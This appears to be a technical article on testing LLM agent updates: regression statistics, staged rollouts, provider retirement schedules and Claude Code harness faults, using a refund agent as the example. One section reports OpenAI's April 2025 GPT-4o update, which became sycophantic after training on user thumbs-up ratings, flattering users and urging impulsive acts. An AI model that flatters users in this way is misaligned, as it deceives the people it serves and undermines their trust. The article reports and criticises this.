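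An operator whose harness runs the raw output would have seen most of its tasks fail, while one whose harness removes the code fences would have seen an improvement. The test suite should therefore run the output through the same harness as production, and also record whether the content is correct apart from its formatting.

Formatting mattered even more in the study's only test of an agent, which searched Wikipedia to answer questions that need several sources. The agent got 1.2% of answers exactly right with the March version of GPT-4 and 37.8% with the June version. The March version often didn't use the format the agent's software expected, so the software returned an error even when the model had found the answer. A customer who read only the prime number results would have expected the June version to do worse.

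OpenAI offered the March and June versions as separate snapshots and customers could pin either one, so none of these changes were silent. Chishti and colleagues mistakenly describe the fall from 52% to 10% as happening "without any version change".

### When the average hides regressions

Suppose the shop runs 200 refund tasks once on each version:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
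| **Old version passes** | 168 | 12 |
| **Old version fails** | 12 | 8 |

Both versions pass 180 of the 200 tasks, so the score stays at 90%. But the new version fails 12 tasks, or 6% of the suite, that the old version passed. If all 12 are refunds to customers who paid by gift card, the update has broken something important without changing the score. The shop has to compare the results task by task to find this.

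In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) measured how common such losses are. They compared old and new versions of five open models with 7 to 9 billion weights, and counted how many of the old version's correct answers the new version got wrong. The table shows results for two of their six benchmarks, MMLU-Pro (difficult multiple-choice questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics).

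| Update | MMLU-Pro: change in score | MMLU-Pro: correct answers lost | GSM8K: change in score | GSM8K: correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | +2.1 points | 29.3% | +3.1 points | 2.6% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | −0.6 | 29.1% | +4.8 | 8.1% |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | +1.8 | 28.3% | +12.7 | 23.6% |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | +8.2 | 27.4% | +9.2 | 4.2% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | +14.2 | 24.7% | +35.6 | 4.9% |

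The losses of almost 30% probably overstate what the shop would see. On MMLU-Pro the models had to choose an option without reasoning first, and the old versions got only 28% to 42% right, so some of the lost answers were presumably lucky guesses. Qwen2.5 is a closer match for a working agent because it solved 91% of the mathematics problems. Its successor scored higher but still failed 31 of the 1,196 problems that Qwen2.5 solved.

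An update can also improve one measure of quality while worsening another. *ReCatcher* (Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that compares two models on Python programming. Each model writes ten solutions to every task. The tool runs unit tests, searches the code for flaws such as missing imports (lines that load a library the code needs), and measures speed and memory use. It compares speed only on tasks that both models solved, since fast but wrong code is no improvement. The tasks were 164 short puzzles and 1,140 practical problems that call software libraries.

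| Measure | GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o | GPT-4o to GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct code, puzzles | 4.2 points better | 3.5 points better |
| Correct code, practical tasks | 12.2 points worse | 11.4 points better |
| Missing imports or declarations, puzzles | 10.7 points worse | 10.6 points better |
| Missing imports or declarations, practical tasks | 51.6 points worse | 28.3 points better |
| Tasks with slower code, puzzles | 0% | 80.5% |
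| Tasks with slower code, practical tasks | 20.0% | 15.4% |

Someone who tested GPT-4o only on puzzles would have accepted it, but might have rejected it after testing it on practical tasks. Missing imports may explain much of the drop in correct code, since code can't run without the imports it needs. If so, the fault would be easy to fix, like the Markdown fences of 2023. The 80.5% is the share of puzzles with slower code, although the paper's summary describes it as a performance degradation of up to 80%. That code could be slower by a few percent or by half.

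### Separating regressions from chance

An agent's results vary from run to run, so the 12 newly failed tasks may not be regressions. Suppose an unchanged agent has a 90% chance of passing each task on each run. Its results would then differ between two runs on about 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of tasks. Of 200 tasks, about 18 would newly fail and about 18 would newly pass. Real agents usually pass some tasks almost every time and others rarely, so fewer of their results change between runs.

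The shop can measure this variation by running the old version twice. Chen and colleagues did this with the March and June versions of GPT-3.5, using opinion questions. The March version changed 2.8% of its answers when asked the same questions again, and the June version changed 7.0%. Between the two versions, 27% of the answers changed, far more than chance would explain.

For a single run of each version, McNemar's test is the standard way to compare the totals. It ignores the tasks on which both versions had the same result. If neither version is better, each remaining task is equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like a coin toss. With 15 losses and 5 gains, the p-value is twice the probability of at least 15 heads in 20 tosses:

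p = 2 × [C(20,15) + C(20,16) + … + C(20,20)] / 2²⁰ = 2 × 21,700 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.04

If an agent passed 180 of 200 tasks before an update and 170 after it, 15 tasks might have gone from pass to fail and 5 from fail to pass. If the update were equally likely to break a task or fix one, each of these 20 changes would be like a fair coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would then have a probability of about 0.04, which is fair evidence that the new version is worse. A test that treated the two totals as unrelated samples would give a p-value of about 0.13, because it would ignore which tasks changed.

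With 12 losses and 12 gains, McNemar's test gives a p-value of 1, which means only that there is no sign of a difference in the overall score. Someone still has to read the 12 failed runs, and the shop should run those tasks again, perhaps ten times on each version. It should judge them by the new runs alone, because it picked the tasks for their bad results the first time. If the old version passes a task ten times out of ten and the new version passes it three times, the regression is almost certainly real (p ≈ 0.003), but a difference of ten passes to eight could easily be chance.

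If every task has several runs, the shop can compute each task's change in pass rate and average the changes. It can get the p-value from a permutation test that randomly swaps the labels "old" and "new" within each task.

### How many runs are enough

Small declines take a surprising number of runs to detect. Suppose the old version succeeds on 90% of tasks and the new one on 87%. The shop wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall, with a two-sided test at the 5% level. If it tests the two versions on separate samples, each version needs

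n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.87 × 0.13) / 0.03² ≈ 1,770 runs

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The second bracket measures how much the results vary, and 0.03 is the difference to detect. Because the difference is squared, detecting a fall half as large takes about four times as many runs.

Using the same tasks for both versions greatly reduces the number needed. If 5% of tasks newly fail and 2% newly pass, the pass rate again falls by three points, but about 610 tasks, each run once on both versions, are enough to detect it. Running 61 tasks ten times each would give a precise result for those tasks but show little about other kinds of request.

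At the 5 cents per refund estimated earlier for GPT-6 Sol, 1,770 runs on each of two versions would cost about $177. It is harder to write hundreds of good tasks and decide the right result for each.

A suite of 200 tasks is still worth having, but the shop can't conclude from an unchanged score that the agent performs as well as before. With 12 tasks newly failed and 12 newly passed, the 95% interval for the true change runs from about −4.8 to +4.8 percentage points. The new version could therefore be four points worse, even though the measured difference isn't statistically significant.

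Rare but serious errors need a separate calculation. If the agent makes no wrong payment in 60 runs, the true rate could still be almost 5%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, the shop needs about 300 runs with no wrong payments.

### Contracts and gates

The operator should decide what it will accept before it sees the test results, or it will be tempted to excuse a failure in a model it already wants. Chishti and colleagues propose that the operator write a production contract, a list of required behaviors with measurable limits, then group the tests by the risk they cover and score each group separately. A compatibility gate compares each score with its limit and holds the update for review if any score falls short.

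In their example, a programming assistant must pass more than 95% of the tests for database code, get the output format right every time, and commit no security violations. A contract for the refund agent might look like this:

| Risk | What the shop measures | Limit for accepting the update |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments | Payments to ineligible customers or of the wrong amount | None in 300 runs |
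| Rejected customers | Valid claims settled | The 95% interval rules out a fall of more than 5 points |
| Broken handover | Cases over $200 that reach staff with an order number | All runs |
| Cost | Average cost per refund | At most 20% above the old version |

Under the second limit, the shop must show that the new version is nearly as good as the old one. If the rule blocked only statistically significant declines, the shop could pass an update more easily by running fewer tests, because a small suite rarely produces a significant result.

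With many groups, some will fail by chance. If the shop tested 20 independent groups at the 5% level, an unchanged agent would trigger at least one false alarm 64% of the time. Rerunning the failed groups removes most false alarms. But the shop should investigate a wrong payment even if it doesn't happen again.

The proposed procedure is more convincing than the experiment. Chishti and colleagues ran 25 prompts by hand in Claude's web interface on seven models. Functions for database access and login stayed stable, while tasks with structured output varied more. Opus 4.5, for example, wrapped its output in extra data. The web interface doesn't show exact model versions, and Anthropic gives its chat apps their own system prompts, so some differences may not come from the models. The researchers leave open how to set the limits and how many runs to require.

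### Running only part of the suite

A refund costs cents to test, but an agent that repairs software may work on one task for an hour. Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026), in *CASPER*, present a method for finding regressions without repeating the whole suite:

1. Run all tasks on the old version and keep the logs.
2. Compute ten measures of the agent's conduct from each log, such as the share of steps it spent on testing.
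3. Divide the tasks into small groups, called slices, in which the agent behaved similarly and either mostly passed or mostly failed.
4. After an update, run one to four tasks from each slice.
5. Rank the slices by how likely they are to have become worse, based on new failures and changed conduct, and examine the top of the list first.

The evaluation used mini-swe-agent, an open-source agent that repairs software, and 500 real bug reports. It covered two model changes and two prompt changes made by the agent's developers.

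| Change | Success before | Success after | Slices with more failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
| Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| New instructions for submitting work | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| Tool calls in place of commands written as text | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

In three of the four cases, the agent's score improved but some slices got worse. The third case shows why prompt edits are worth testing. The developers mainly renamed the command for submitting a repair and clarified when to use it, and the success rate was almost six points lower afterwards.

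The number of worse slices is probably too high, though. Muse and colleagues counted a slice as worse if it had even one more failure, and each slice holds only 5 to 19 tasks. They also built the slices from the old version's results. A slice where every task passed can't improve, so any random failure in the second run makes it look worse. They set the temperature to zero to limit randomness, but didn't run the old version twice to see how many slices would get worse by chance.

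The ranking was better than a random order, but far from perfect. The researchers scored it by how early in the list the worse slices appeared, with 1 as the upper limit. For the two Claude models, a random order scored 0.41, while CASPER scored 0.47 with one task per slice and 0.60 with four. These results are from the best of 12 variants, on sets in which half the slices had become worse, a larger share than in most real updates. Running four tasks from each of 52 slices also means running 208 of the 500 tasks, so the method skips a little over half of them, before anyone examines the suspicious slices more closely.

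The shop doesn't need this method because it can afford to run every test. An operator whose tasks are expensive to run could use the method to decide which tests to run first, while always running those for the most serious risks.

### Predicting which tasks will break

If an operator could predict regressions, it could send the risky requests to the old model or to a person. Sheng and Lu tested several warning signs. The simplest is confidence, the probability the new model assigns to its own answer. Another, likelihood drift, compares the new answer's probability under the two models. If the answer's tokens have an average log probability of −0.2 under the new model and −0.9 under the old one, the drift is 0.7, and the old model would have been unlikely to give that answer.

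The best warning sign depended on the task. For multiple-choice questions, it was low confidence. On MMLU-Pro, low confidence ranked an answer the updated model got wrong above one it still got right 82% to 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Likelihood drift and a related measure added the most on programming and harder mathematics. But these results cover only questions the old model had answered correctly, and an operator doesn't know which those are when a new request arrives. Across all questions, the rate for confidence was only 59% to 63%.

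The researchers also simulated sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. In the best of three examples, this recovered 29% of the lost answers and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. In the other two, using likelihood drift or the related measure to choose the requests produced no net gain, because the old model got some requests wrong that the new one would have answered correctly. The researchers picked the examples after seeing the results, so an operator should expect smaller gains. Most of the signs also require access to both models' internal probabilities, which providers of closed models often withhold.

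In the study, updates tended to break the MMLU-Pro questions that the old model had found hard. But on one of the two programming benchmarks, the old model's confidence was little better than chance at identifying the losses. That result is uncertain because the benchmark had only 10 to 17 losses per update. Still, the shop shouldn't drop easy refunds from its suite just because the agent has always handled them well.

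### From single answers to agents

Most of these studies did not test agents:

| Work | What it tested | On agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Two versions each of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, eight kinds of task | One of the eight |
| Abbassi and colleagues | Six model changes, Python programming | No |
| Chishti and colleagues | Seven Claude models, 25 prompts | No |
| Sheng and Lu | Five updates of small open models, six benchmarks | No |
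| Muse and colleagues | Two model and two prompt changes, 500 software repairs | Yes, one agent |

Tests of single answers can underestimate how much an update affects an agent, because errors add up over several steps. If a refund takes five steps and each succeeds 98% of the time, the whole refund succeeds about 90% of the time. If an update lowers each step to 97%, that rate falls to about 86%. Tests of single answers can also overestimate the effect, since an agent may notice an error message and try again. Only a test of the complete agent will show whether the accumulated errors or the retries have the larger effect.

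The shop should therefore run the whole suite for every new model, harness release or change to the refund policy, and after any lasting alarm from its endpoint monitor. If the only change is a corrected typo, the 20 or 30 highest-stakes tasks are enough. Because 200 tasks can't cover everything customers will ask, a version that passes should first handle only a small share of real requests.

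## Releasing an update and replacing a retired model

A new version that passes the regression suite has handled only requests that the shop chose. To see how it handles others, the shop can run it on copies of live requests and then give it a small share of the real ones, keeping the old version ready to take over. This takes several weeks. When a provider retires a model, the shop has to fit this work into the notice period, which has recently ranged from two weeks or less to six months.

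### Running the new version on copied requests

For about a week, the harness sends every incoming request to both versions. The old version answers the customer and pays the refund, while the new version works on a copy and can look things up but not act. If the new version calls `issue_refund`, the harness records the amount, blocks the call, and returns a fake success message so the run can continue. The shop then compares what the old version paid with what the new version would have paid.

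Timing can make the old and new versions disagree for reasons unrelated to the update. If the old version refunds $45 for the cracked kettle and the new version looks up the order a second later, the record already shows the refund. The new version correctly declines to pay again, and the log shows a disagreement. To prevent this, the harness should save each record the old version reads and give the new version the same copy.

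Conversations are harder to compare because the customer sees only the old version's replies. If the old version asks for a photograph and the new one would have asked for an order number, the customer's next message won't answer the new version's question, so the comparison is fair only until the two versions' replies first differ.

Copying 1,000 requests a day to the new version costs $350 a week at 5 cents a refund, the earlier estimate for GPT-6 Sol. Reading the results takes more effort, because if the versions disagree on 4% of requests, someone has 40 cases a day to look at. Some of these disagreements will be due to chance, and the shop can find out how many by sending the copies to the old version instead for a day.

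### Giving the new version real refunds

Next, the shop could let the new version settle 5% of refunds, or 50 a day. The harness should select these refunds by order number so that a customer doesn't get a different version with each message. It can use a hash to turn each order number into a value from 0 to 99 and send orders with values below 5 to the new version. When the shop raises the limit to 20, the orders already with the new version stay there.

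With 50 refunds a day, a member of staff can check every payment. Six days without a wrong one would make 300 clean refunds, the same limit that the shop set for the tests. A small fall in the success rate takes longer to detect. Suppose again that the old version succeeds on 90% of requests and the new one on 87%. The old version now handles 19 times as many requests, so its rate is more certain, and the new version needs

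n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.87 × 0.13 + 0.90 × 0.10 / 19) / 0.03² ≈ 1,030 refunds

At 5% of refunds, or 50 a day, the new version takes three weeks to handle enough for the comparison. At 20%, the old version handles 4 refunds for each one the new version handles, instead of 19, so the new version has to handle more, about 1,180. But at 200 a day, that takes only six days. So it makes sense to look for serious errors at 5% and for small declines at 20%.

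### Stopping and going back

The shop should decide before the release what would end it. Its list might look like this:

| Measure | When the shop knows | Stop the release if |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments | Within a day, from staff checks and the payment statement | There is one |
| Total paid out | Within minutes | It reaches twice the usual daily amount for that share of orders |
| Failed or refused requests | Within minutes | Three occur in a row |
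| Cases passed to staff | Daily | The share is 10 points above the old version's for two days |
| Complaints and disputed payments | After days or weeks | Staff trace a pattern to the new version |

The harness can apply the limits on payouts and failed requests without waiting for staff, which matters at night. A daily significance test would be a poor addition, because if the shop tests the accumulated results at the 5% level every day, an unchanged agent has about a one in four chance of triggering a false alarm within 20 days. The shop should instead run one test on a date fixed in advance, or use a method designed for repeated checks, such as the e-values in Stability Monitor.

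To reverse an update, a team must restore everything that changed, including the model name, harness, system prompt, skill and settings. If an engineer added a line to the prompt to correct a habit of the new model, that line might make the old model overcorrect. If the team stores each combination as one numbered release, it can return to the previous one by changing a single setting. It should test this rollback before releasing the update, when nothing yet depends on the rollback working.

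A rollback doesn't recover money the agent has already paid out. The shop also needs a list of the orders the new version handled, so staff can correct them.

Rolling back an update also requires the old model to still be available. A customer who moved from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash in early October 2026 and found a regression on October 9 could not have gone back through the Gemini API, because Google had redirected the old model's name on October 8.

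### Tasks caught in the middle

Some refunds take days because the agent has to wait for a photograph or a parcel. If the agent is updated during the wait, the new version carries out the remaining steps in a conversation that already contains the old version's results.

Suppose the shop adds a tool called `get_fraud_score`, which another company runs. It returns a number from 0 to 100, where a high number means that fraud is likely. The refund skill tells the agent to pay if the score is below 30 and otherwise pass the case to staff. One customer wants refunds for two items. Between the two checks, the vendor reverses the scale so that a high number means that the customer is trustworthy:

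| Step | Scale in use | Score | What the score means | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headphones | Old | 91 | Probably fraud | Passes the case to staff |
| Speaker, an hour later | New | 9 | Probably fraud | Pays |

Both calls are valid and return correct scores. Having the first score in the conversation may even make things worse, because the model could treat the fall from 91 to 9 as a sign that the customer has been cleared.

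The shop can let each task finish on the release it started with, for the parts it controls. New tasks go to the new release, and the old one keeps running until its last task is done or a deadline passes. The shop can't do this for the vendor's remote tool, but the harness can store the hash of the tool's definition with each result and stop the task if the hash changes. A clear field name would help more, because a change from `fraud_risk` to `trust` would be obvious, while a field called `score` would keep the same name when its meaning changed.

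A stopped task should restart from the customer's request and repeat its lookups. To avoid paying a refund twice, the harness can attach a unique reference to each refund, provided the payment system accepts each reference only once.

Google made a similar change when it replaced its hosted Antigravity agent on September 17, 2026. The old tool for reading files took a starting position in bytes, and the new one takes line numbers. If an agent had noted "continue at 4,000", the number would now point to a different place in the file. Google also renamed the tool and its parameters, so an old call would at least fail visibly. The old agent stayed available for 18 days, long enough for most running tasks to finish.

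Moving a running task to a newer model may also fail outright. According to Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash*, the model doesn't accept a conversation history that ends with a model turn, and empty turns can cause errors. The harness would have to fix such a history before continuing the task.

Tasks that wait in a queue have the same problem. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* describe an option to run agents at half price for customers who accept a 24-hour target for each request. A refund task queued in the evening may run the next day with a different set of tools.

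Since December 3, 2026, developers using some Gemini 4 models have been able to add or remove tools and send new system instructions mid-conversation. The feature is still in preview, according to *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* on Releasebot, a site that republishes companies' announcements. The shop could use it to tell the model that earlier fraud scores used the opposite scale. For an agent that pays out money, starting a new conversation is safer than relying on the model not to confuse the two scales.

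### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A gradual release only helps if someone is measuring what has gone wrong. OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o in several ways, including a trial with a small number of users, but still had to withdraw it from ChatGPT within days because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

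OpenAI explained the failure in two posts. The fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the company trains such updates by rating the model's responses with several reward signals and making highly rated responses more likely. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

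The shorter post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out a few days earlier and attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The two explanations are compatible, but neither post includes an experiment that removes one change at a time, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the problem came from the thumbs-up data.

| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
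| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the update |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the behavior was slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

The expert testers didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the numbers. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

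The trial had a weakness that more users wouldn't have fixed. OpenAI uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one measure in such trials, and it had just trained the model on the same kind of ratings. A model that had learned to please people in the moment would therefore do well. The refund shop would make the same mistake if it judged a new version by customer satisfaction, because customers will be happy with an agent that pays every claim.

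OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, which was quick and reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours to keep the service stable. The refund shop could also respond in two steps, first limiting the damage as fast as possible, such as by sending all refunds to staff, and then restoring the previous version.

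This was a silent change for users. OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle, so it gave no advance notice, and its release notes contained little detail about what was different. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI then promised to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a release, even when the trial results look good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try an update early. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. The shop can easily adopt the first promise by letting whoever reads the transcripts veto a release.

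### How much notice providers give

The shop chooses the date of most releases, but a model's provider decides when to retire it. The table compares the rules of three developers and two cloud companies, Google Cloud and DigitalOcean. DigitalOcean resells models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Provider | Minimum notice | How customers find out | Requests after retirement | Old weights |
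|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months; 3 for specialized variants and image models; as little as 2 weeks or so for previews | Email to active customers, documentation, and a `shutdown_date` field that programs can read | Fail, except on dedicated capacity | No commitment in its deprecation policy |
| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | Documentation, and email to active customers of its own API | Fail with a 404 error | Long-term preservation |
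| Google, Gemini API | Varies, as the cases below show | Release notes | Fail, or go to a newer model at that model's price | No commitment in its release notes |
| Google Cloud | Google sets a date once the next stable version is out, and blocks new access a month before | Documentation and email | Usually fail with a 404 error | No commitment in its lifecycle policy |
| DigitalOcean | Set stages, which it may change to match the developer's dates | Repeated emails | Fail with a 404 error | Depends on the model's developer |

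The actual notice periods differ even more:

| Model | Notice | Last day or redirect | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and o3 | June 11, 2026 | December 11, 2026 | 183 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 18, 2026 | June 1, 2026 | 103 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots | October 14, 2026 | January 14, 2027 | 92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 30, 2026 | November 30, 2026 | 61 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 23, 2026 | January 22, 2027 | 60 |
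| Gemini 2.5 Pro | November 2, 2026 | December 1, 2026 | 29 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 1, 2026 | December 15, 2026 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | October 8, 2026 | October 8, 2026 | 0 |

OpenAI gave 92 days' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, half of what it promises for generally available models. Its policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance, but the company gave no reason in this case. It gave six months' notice for GPT-5.3-Codex, a specialized variant for which it promises three.

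Anthropic now gives customers less notice before it retires a model, according to the dates in its *Model deprecations*. In 2025, it gave about six months' notice for Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3, but every retirement announced in 2026 came with 60 to 62 days' notice. However, it publishes an earliest possible retirement date for each active model, usually about a year after release.

Google gives its customers the least information for planning. On September 18, 2026, it wrote that its Gemini 2.5 models were not deprecated and would stay available until further notice. Six weeks later, it announced that requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro would go to Gemini 3.8 Flash from December 1. Releasebot lists several incompatible changes between the two, including stricter checks on tool calls. Google will retire Gemini 4 Argon nine weeks after its general release on October 13, and warns that the replacement,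 Gemini 4 Carbon, may use more tokens on complex tasks. Carbon's introductory price ended on November 30, which raises the cost of processing a typical refund from 5 cents to 10.

The same model can have different retirement dates on different platforms. On November 16, Google Cloud still listed Gemini 3.7 Flash as supported, more than five weeks after the Gemini API began redirecting requests for it. Anthropic says Amazon Bedrock and Google's Claude service set their own schedules, and tells customers of any cloud platform not to rely on email notice.

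Even the announced date can be uncertain. In the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, a customer reported that Google's email gave October 20, 2026, as the date the model's status would change, while its documentation appeared to give October 16. The customer's family wellness app had to process its data in Canada, where Google offered none of the recommended replacements. Gemini 3.8 Flash became available there on November 9, about three weeks after both dates.

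Providers can also postpone a shutdown. An email from OpenAI, posted in the forum thread *Deprecation notice*, gave July 23, 2026, as the shutdown date for a speech model from March 2025. OpenAI later listed the model's shutdown date as January 6, 2027.

A retirement can also remove the tools an operator uses for testing. OpenAI scheduled its hosted evaluation service and stored prompts for shutdown on November 30, 2026, so customers who kept their test suites or prompts there had to move them. Fine-tuned models are retired with their base model, and from January 6, 2027, OpenAI's existing self-serve customers can't create new ones. An operator who depends on a fine-tuned model may have no equivalent to move to. Operators who keep their regression suite, prompts and training examples in their own repository lose only the tuned model.

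### Disputed retirements

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. Many users objected because they valued the older model's warm, conversational style, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, assured them that they would get plenty of notice before any future retirement, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI to retire older ChatGPT models including GPT‑4o on February 13* (2026).

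On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13. That was 15 days' notice, about what OpenAI gives developers who use preview models. Business customers could keep GPT-4o inside Custom GPTs, assistants they had configured themselves, until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. OpenAI's schedule keeps the dated snapshots of GPT-4o available to developers until January 2027, although VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* suggested that programs would lose the model that February.

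OpenAI (2026) said it had brought GPT-4o back because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model. It justified the final retirement by citing improvements in newer models and low usage. Tech Digest's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o and other older ChatGPT models in February 2026* (2026) reported that only 0.1% of daily users still chose GPT-4o. That figure may understate demand, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying subscribers and people on the free plan couldn't choose it. Even 0.1% is 100,000 people for every 100 million daily users. One of these users, in a post quoted by Nairametrics, described having been a loyal paying customer of both ChatGPT and the API.

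Developers tend to object for more practical reasons. In the forum thread *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, one developer wrote that a retired preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had been the only model to do a simple task reliably. The developer said that Gemini 3 Flash gave invented answers 90% of the time and that Gemini 3.1 would cost too much. The developer mentioned thousands of logs but didn't publish them, so others can't check the 90% figure. Google had given three weeks' notice before retiring the Flash-Lite preview.

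Providers retire old models mainly because of cost. Each old model they keep available uses processors that could run a new one, and Anthropic says it retires models to make room for new releases. In its email to developers, OpenAI cited reliability and a simpler choice of models. Both companies also describe their newer models as safer, which is a reason to encourage customers to switch but doesn't by itself explain why the old models must be retired.

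Anthropic acknowledges that retiring a model takes it away from users who value it and prevents researchers from continuing or comparing studies. After Opus 4.5 retires in January, for example, nobody will be able to use Anthropic's own API to repeat Choi and colleagues' retail tests of the model. Anthropic also mentions risks to safety and to model welfare, which matters if models have interests that deserve moral consideration. In November 2025 it committed to preserving model weights for the long term, and it hopes to make past models publicly available again eventually.

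Keeping a model's weights is much cheaper than keeping the model in service, and it keeps later research possible, but it doesn't help an operator whose agent stops working in January. If Anthropic did bring a model back, the model would probably run on newer serving software and hardware, so its outputs might not match the old ones exactly.

### A timetable for the refund agent

Suppose the refund agent runs on Claude Opus 4.5. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic announced the model's retirement and recommended Claude Opus 5.5 as the replacement. Requests to the old model will start to fail on January 22, so the shop can schedule the switch by working back from that date.

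It should leave two weeks at the end when the new model does all the new work and the old one is still available. Before that, the new model should process copied requests for a week, then handle 5% of refunds for six days and 20% for another six. The copied requests would then start on December 20, leaving just under four weeks for preparation and testing.

| Date | Days left | Work |
|---|---|---|
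| November 23 | 60 | Confirm the date for the platform in use. Export Anthropic's usage report to find every program that requests the model. |
| November 25 | 58 | Adapt the requests. Opus 5.5 returns an error if a request sets a temperature other than the default. |
| November 30 | 53 | Run the regression suite on the old model and two candidates, and adjust the prompt. |
| December 14 | 39 | Run the tasks that the shop had set aside, then choose a model. |
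| December 20 | 33 | Start the copied requests. |
| December 27 | 26 | Give the new model 5% of refunds, with staff checking every payment. |
| January 2 | 20 | Raise the share to 20%. |
| January 8 | 14 | Send all new refunds to the new model. Let old tasks finish on Opus 4.5. |
| January 20 | 2 | Pass any unfinished old tasks to staff. |
| January 22 | 0 | Opus 4.5 retires. Make the second candidate the fallback. |

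The shop tests two candidates because it wouldn't have time to start again. If it tested only Opus 5.5 and rejected it on December 14, another model would need 47 days (two weeks of testing and 33 days of gradual release), but only 39 days would be left.

This plan also puts the first real refunds just after Christmas, when a shop has many returns and few staff to check them. The shop could avoid that by starting earlier, without waiting for a retirement notice. Opus 5.5 won't retire before September 22, 2027, so the shop could schedule its next round of tests for that summer.

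The same steps would fit easily in the six months that OpenAI gave for GPT-5. The gradual release alone would take longer than the 29 days given for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the two weeks that Google allowed for Gemini 4 Argon, the shop could run its test suite and perhaps a few days of copied requests, so an agent on such a model needs a replacement that has passed the tests before the notice arrives.

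## Finding the cause when an agent gets worse

When an agent gets worse, the cause is often the tools or infrastructure around the model, as The Decoder observes in *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, though users usually blame the model itself. The best-documented example is Claude Code, which users complained about for weeks in the spring of 2026. On April 23, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explained that three changes to the harness had made the agent worse, while the model endpoint hadn't changed. The changes also affected the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building other agents, so an agent like the shop's could have had the same faults.

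### Three faults in seven weeks

The first change was to the default for Claude Code's effort level, a setting sent with each request that controls how long the model reasons before it acts. At the high level, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen seemed frozen, so on March 4 Anthropic lowered the default to medium. In Anthropic's own tests, medium was much faster and only slightly less capable on most tasks. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on the default.

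The second was a bug in how the harness handled old conversations. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the history as a record of why the model took each step. Anthropic caches the processed text of a conversation to make the next request cheaper, but the cache expires when the user is away. On March 26, Anthropic began to drop old reasoning when a user returned after more than an hour, because the model would have to process the history again anyway. The harness should have done this once, but it did so on every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the latest block of reasoning.

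Suppose the refund agent works out that a customer has already received $20 in store credit for the $45 kettle and should get only $25. The customer then takes two hours to send a photograph. With this bug, the record of the credit would still be in the history, but the agent's reasoning about it would soon be deleted, and the agent might pay the full $45. Claude Code users noticed that it forgot things, repeated itself and made odd choices of tools. Anthropic believes the bug also used up their usage limits faster, because each deletion changed the history so that it no longer matched the cached copy.

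The third change was to the system prompt. Opus 4.7 tended to write too much, so on April 16 Anthropic added a line instructing it to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Together with other prompt changes, this line made the model's code worse.

In this timeline, each character stands for one day and # marks a day on which the change was active:

```
                           Mar 4  11     18     25     Apr 1  8      15     22
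Medium effort, Team plan   ##################################................
Medium effort, Max plan    #################################################.
Lost reasoning             ......................###############.............
Word limits                ...........................................####...
```

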